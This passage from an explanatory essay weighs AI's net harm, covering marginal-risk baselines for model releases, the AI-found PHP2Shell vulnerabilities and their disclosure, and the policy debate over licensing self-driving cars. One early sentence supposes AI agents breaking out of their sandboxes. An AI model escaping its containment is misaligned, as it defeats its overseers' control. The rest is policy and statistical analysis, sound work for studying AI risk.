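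The objection is that every company can excuse its own small addition while the total grows. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year, and each of ten new models adds 0.2 percentage points compared with the tools available just before its release. Under a rule that permits any addition below 0.5 points, all ten could be released, and the chance would triple to 3%. Two companies about to release equally dangerous models could also each argue that the other's release makes its own harmless.

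Regulators could prevent this by measuring every model against the tools available on a fixed date, or by limiting the total. They would then see the increase, though they would still have to decide how much of it each company was responsible for.

The availability of a rival's model does not excuse harm by agents that escape. An attacker who uses a rival's model may not need OpenAI's, so one can substitute for the other. But if a rival's agents also break out of their sandboxes, that break-in adds to the one by OpenAI's agents.

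### The PHP flaws: did defence gain more than attack?

AI can also reduce harm by finding software flaws that people can then fix. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that a 2024 audit had already led PHP's maintainers to one of the flaws. They knew of no way to use it to take over a server, disagreed about how to fix it, and repeatedly postponed the work. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* that researchers at the security firm Calif raised the alarm in August 2026, while working in an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted cybersecurity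 models. Calif used AI to develop working attacks, and the organisations involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the fixes were ready on 21 October. Word got out early, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

The evidence about attacks is confusing. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported attempts from 17 October, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argued that such reports didn't hold up. The American cybersecurity agency confirmed on 26 October that attackers were exploiting the flaws. But according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a report linking the flaws to a breach at a European government agency.

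The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the best-documented attack. On 25 October an attacker who appeared to be using AI took over 25 servers in four countries, including three on a US government-affiliated network. Whittaker (2026) still concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that mass hacking had been "largely averted". By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known attacks can't settle this, because it could result from either a successful defence or an exaggerated threat.

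Whether AI reduced harm here depends on the baseline. Without AI, the flaw from 2024 might have stayed unexploited for years, so AI may have increased harm so far, counting the 25 servers and the cost of the shutdowns. But attackers now have AI too, and without Calif's audit they might have found the flaws first and attacked websites before a fix was available. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the problem before attackers did. A world in which attackers have AI is the right baseline for deciding whether to pay for more audits, but estimating AI's overall effect on software security requires comparison with a world without AI.

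Publishing a fix can also put some people in more danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. In July 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in WordPress, a popular website builder, about 90 minutes after its developers released a fix, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Barnes (2026) notes in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that PHP fixes reach servers more slowly than browser updates reach users. A security consultant told Alspach that small and medium-sized businesses would suffer most, because they can't afford to react as quickly as large ones.

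Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers would have hacked 2% of websites if defenders had never found the flaws. After the flaws are published, attackers hack none of the websites that install the fix and 15% of those that don't. The total number of hacked websites then falls only if fewer than about 13% of websites go without the fix. If attackers with AI would have hacked 10% of websites without the audit, the audit reduces harm as long as fewer than two thirds of websites go without the fix.

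So far, the audit seems to have helped defenders more than attackers. Defenders had about two months to prepare, and the known damage is tiny compared with the number of websites at risk. But intruders can stay hidden for months, so the count of 25 servers is a minimum. The repair was also incomplete. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that another flaw had reopened the same route.

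Kapoor and colleagues assumed in 2024 that defenders would have better tools. The case supports that assumption, but it also shows how short the defenders' lead can be. Calif had OpenAI's restricted models in August. Four days after the fixes came out, the attacker behind the 25 servers had a custom-built attack, and The Hacker News reports signs that widely available AI tools helped write it.

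## Is a lower total enough? The argument over deploying AI that is safer than people

Even if an estimate of net system harm were exactly right and showed that an AI would injure fewer people than the humans it replaces, regulators would still have to decide whether that is enough reason to allow the AI. Most of this debate is about self-driving cars.

### RAND's case for early release

The best-known argument for a low safety threshold is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting never saved more lives under any conditions they tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

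Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that calculates deaths each year with and without self-driving cars from the user's assumptions, rather than forecasting them. The user enters how fast travel would grow without self-driving cars, how much safer other cars will become, how quickly people will adopt self-driving cars, how much these will change the amount of travel, and how safe they will be at first and later. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of the 500 scenarios the researchers examined.

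| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer than human drivers | by 2035 | by 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Most of the gap comes from when people start buying the cars. A simple model can assume that adoption and safety both grow in straight lines between the dates in the table. Scaled to match RAND's total for early release, it gives 566,000 lives saved by cars released in 2040, close to RAND's own figure. If the early cars took until 2040 to become 90% safer, they would save only about 25,000 fewer lives. But if they never got beyond 10% safer, they would save about 126,000 in total, far fewer than the better cars released in 2040. The case for early release therefore depends on the cars continuing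 to improve, but not on early release speeding up that improvement by much.

Waymo's record suggests that self-driving cars can improve quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark after driving about 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. Waymo would already meet a rule demanding 75% fewer injury crashes, so setting a high bar may lead to fewer deaths than RAND's scenarios suggest. Other companies might take much longer to reach it.

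The assumption about travel matters more when the safety gain is small. If cars that were 10% safer drove 15% more miles than the cars they replaced, the increase the New York researchers calculated for robotaxis replacing Ubers and Lyfts, crashes would rise by 3.5%. An 11% increase in driving would cancel the benefit.

Regulators would also find it hard to tell whether a car was 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The American death rate is roughly one per 74 million miles. A fleet with a rate 10% lower would have to drive about 56 billion miles, about 200 times as far as Waymo has driven, for an 80% chance of showing the difference. For injury crashes, 200 million miles would be enough at Waymo's benchmark rate, but only if the benchmark were accurate to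 well within 10%. Waymo once changed its benchmark by 29% when it adjusted for where its cars drive.

CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles before we can trust* (2025) describes a newer version of the argument for deploying quickly. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, compared Waymo's results to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment is clearly working. The comparison is reasonable for injuries, but Waymo chose its own cities and roads, whereas a trial assigns patients at random. There is also much less data on deaths.

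Kalra herself did not conclude that regulators should approve any car that beats the average driver. She warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the best threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, when RAND published the study. RAND says that he and his employers had no influence on it.)

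### Who bears the remaining risk

A lower total can leave some people in more danger. Suppose two AI systems would each reduce a country's road deaths from 1,000 a year to 900.

| Deaths per year | Car occupants | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| With system A | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| With system B | 600 | 300 | 900 |

System B makes walking 50% more dangerous. The people in the cars get a ride in return for their risk, but many of the pedestrians gain nothing. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that the public is unlikely to accept such a transfer of risk, especially onto vulnerable groups. They cite a European Commission ethics report recommending that no category of road user face a higher risk, even if total harm falls.

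Taken literally, that rule would block a system that saved 500 car occupants a year and cost one additional cyclist's life. Which systems it blocks also depends on how finely regulators divide people into groups. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. The victims of almost any system will have something in common if the category is narrow enough, so the rule could forbid nearly every system.

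The school-bus case seems worse than that mainly because engineers could probably prevent those deaths. Koopman and Widen similarly argue that people will object to a pattern of harm that a better design could avoid at reasonable cost. This is a good reason to demand a repair, but a weaker reason to keep the cars off the road if the repair would take years and many more people would die without them in the meantime.

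Little evidence so far suggests that Waymo has moved risk onto pedestrians as a group, though some, such as the children around Austin's school buses, could still be in more danger.

Risk can also move from people in the future to people now. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility of allowing cars that were not yet as safe as human drivers, because using them might improve them faster. Some people would die so that others could have safer roads later. RAND's 10% policy avoids this for the average road user, but not necessarily for every group.

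### Which human driver?

Koopman (2024) attributes 28% of American road deaths to drunk or otherwise impaired driving. Suppose impaired drivers drive very few of the miles. Over a distance in which drivers overall cause 100 deaths, unimpaired drivers alone would cause about 72, and a car that is 10% safer than average would cause 90. An unimpaired driver who switched to that car would be about 25% more likely to kill someone.

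The total still falls if the car replaces drunk and sober driving in their current proportions. It would rise if the buyers were nearly all sober, and fall by much more than 10% if people mainly used the car to get home from bars. A comparison with the average driver therefore gives the right total only if the people who switch are average too. A careful driver also can't use this comparison to decide whether to switch.

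Koopman and Widen also note that the baseline varies by road. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. They describe a "risk subsidy", in which a safety feature hides the harm done by automation. If automatic emergency braking prevents 20 of every 100 deaths and the automated driver adds 10, the car is still 10% safer than older cars, but it would be 20% safer with the braking and a human driver. One analysis they cite estimated that a driver-assistance feature raised crashes by 11% when it was on, even though the cars still did much better than the American fleet.

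A company that can choose its baseline after seeing the results can often pick one that lets it pass. Regulators could prevent this by fixing the baseline in advance and requiring results against several others. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes stayed between 66% and 82% with and without the two largest adjustments to its benchmark, so its cars do better under each of these versions. A 10% advantage would rarely hold across all the baselines tested.

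A very large safety margin would make small errors in the baseline unimportant, but Koopman and Widen acknowledge that it might require more safety than is needed. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* objects to using human driving as the standard, because public transport is far safer than both human-driven and autonomous cars. That comparison makes sense for a city deciding what to spend money on, but it is less relevant to the safety of a trip someone would otherwise have driven.

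### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. *Counterfactual harm*, a 2022 paper by Richens, Beard and Thompson, shows why a total can't reflect that view. In its example, a disease kills half of those who get it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The total is the same, because 20% of patients die under either treatment, but only Treatment 2 causes any of those deaths.

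| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Would have died without treatment, but survive | 30 | 40 |
| Would have lived without treatment, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Net lives saved | 30 | 30 |

A trial that measured only survival rates would show no difference between the treatments. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors would still choose Treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived.

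Their definition compares each person's outcome with what would have happened under a default action, which here is no treatment:

harm = expected value of max(0, outcome under the default − actual outcome)

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1, or 10 patients in every 100. Because of the "max", one patient's recovery can't cancel another's death. Benefit is the same measure for people who end up better off. Benefit minus harm equals the net effect, which is 30 lives for each treatment.

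A decision-maker can then give harm extra weight by counting each death caused as much as w deaths prevented. Treatment 1 is better whenever w is more than 1. If Treatment 2 were improved to cure 85% and kill 15%, it would save 35 lives on balance, but a decision-maker whose w is above about 1.7 would still prefer Treatment 1.

The same weighting can be applied to robotaxis. Any one person's chance of dying on the road in a given year is tiny, so someone killed by a robotaxi would almost certainly have survived the year if people had done all the driving. Suppose robotaxis cause 10 deaths on journeys where human drivers would have caused 100. The net saving is 90 lives, but it consists of about 100 people saved and 10 killed, most of them different people. With a reduction of r in deaths, the robotaxis are acceptable only if

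w × (1 − r) < 1

A car that is 10% safer passes only if w is below 1.11. If killing counts twice as much as failing to save, the car must be more than 50% safer, and if it counts ten times as much, more than 90% safer. People who demand a large safety margin may therefore understand the statistics but give more weight to deaths the AI causes.

However, the result depends on the default. Waymo's model of the Santa Monica collision kept the child's movements the same and replaced only the car's driver. By that comparison, the robotaxi did no harm because a human would have hit the child harder. If human drivers had replaced the whole fleet, traffic that morning would have been slightly different, and there might have been no car in the child's path at all. Richens and colleagues allow different defaults for different purposes, such as a placebo for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice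 for judging negligence.

Another reason to give the distinction less weight on roads than in medicine is that someone causes the road deaths whether or not robotaxis are allowed. A doctor who withholds Treatment 2 leaves patients to a disease, but if a regulator refuses robotaxis, other drivers will still kill pedestrians. The company still has a special responsibility for the deaths its own cars cause, but it is harder to see why the regulator should give each of those deaths several times the weight of any other.

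### Answering for each injury

Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If a computer runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, they want the law to judge its driving by the same standard as a human's and hold the manufacturer responsible.

Without such a rule, the person closest to an accident may take the blame. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly distracted by a phone. Federal investigators also found serious failings in the company's safety culture. The driver took a plea deal and received supervised probation, while Uber settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charge.

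This objection is a good reason to hold a company liable for the crashes it negligently causes, even if its average crash rate is low. It doesn't justify refusing a licence, because the company can pay for those crashes while its cars continue to prevent others. Liability and licensing conflict only if penalties are so heavy that companies withdraw a safer product, which could happen if juries treat machines more harshly than people. In an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff, participants awarded larger punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator, apparently because the alarm was supposed to protect people.

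But fault is a poor measure of total harm. A robotaxi that brakes without warning might be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being legally at fault. Koopman and Widen therefore want automated cars to have a better safety record than human drivers, both in the crashes they cause and in crashes overall.

### How safe people want the cars to be

RAND's scenarios also assume that people will use cars that are only slightly safer than average. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested this in three studies with 4,566 Americans. The first study asked participants what share of the average driver's accidents a ride-hailing car would have to avoid before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Of those asked about a self-driving car, only 11% would ride in one that was 10% safer than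 average.

Part of the reason is that people overrate their own driving. The typical participant thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated themselves more highly demanded safer cars. Participants couldn't rate themselves below average on that scale, so the second study asked them to rank themselves among American drivers. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of them. In both studies, people also demanded more from a self-driving car than from a human driver, except at the lowest levels of safety.

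The third study told half the participants that most people overestimate themselves. These participants' average self-ranking fell from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they became more willing to accept a human driver, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't change significantly. Correcting overconfidence may therefore do little to reduce distrust of machines, which seems to be a partly separate problem.

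These answers were about imaginary cars, and Shariff and colleagues warn that real behaviour could be quite different. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 law article, reports that Waymo was providing over 400,000 trips a week and had 22% of the ride-hailing market for trips within San Francisco in late 2025. Passengers there clearly don't wait for proof about deaths. But Waymo claims a safety advantage of far more than 10%, so its popularity doesn't show that people would accept the cars in RAND's early-release scenario.

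The studies also covered only riding in the cars. A pedestrian can't decline to share the street with them, and someone who wouldn't ride in a robotaxi might be content for others to do so. Potential passengers' demands help predict adoption, but they don't settle what regulators should allow.

### Three legal tests

In 2017, the German government's ethics commission proposed a test close to RAND's. As Koopman and Widen describe its rules, a licence is justified only if the system promises less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". Risks that the technology can't avoid are then acceptable. The commission also required more than a lower total. It rejected trading one person's life against another's in an unavoidable crash, and said such a crash should not shift harm onto people who get no benefit from the automation.

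Britain's 2024 Act sets a higher standard, that of a careful and competent driver, and also requires principles that aim for safer roads overall. The Law Commissions had considered requiring vehicles to be as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) lists obeying traffic law and the Highway Code among the government's ten draft principles. The Department for Transport rejected an even higher standard, arguing that nobody has defined one and that it would delay the safety benefits.

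After launch, the transport secretary must assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year. Government notes published with the bill also promised a fairness principle to protect vulnerable road users, according to PACTS (2024), a road-safety organisation. Such a principle could rule out system B in the earlier table.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025) complains in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* that in practice this standard means only "not dangerous enough to be recalled". The regulator usually looks at one feature at a time. Tesla, for example, recalled 53,822 cars in 2022 because their software let them roll through stop signs. The legal factors include the product's usefulness, so a company could argue that its cars save lives overall. In practice, though, the question is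 whether the company could have reduced the particular risk.

The tests could produce different results for the same fleet. The examples below are invented, and the results are what each test seems to imply.

| Fleet | German positive balance | British standard | US defect law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves deaths but rolls through stop signs | Passes | Fails on driving behaviour | Recall likely |
| 10% safer than the average driver, with no particular fault | Passes | Probably fails | No clear grounds for a recall |
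| Very safe per mile, but adds so much driving that total deaths rise | Passes per mile, fails on the total | Vehicles pass, but the roads get no safer | No clear grounds for a recall |

Under American law, regulators would also struggle to act against a fleet that was worse than human drivers in many small ways. Koopman and Widen think NHTSA would have to expand its approach dramatically to ban a vehicle for its overall crash rate. But regulators can use defect law to address a single fault without taking the fleet off the road, as they did when Waymo's cars stayed in service after the school-bus recall.
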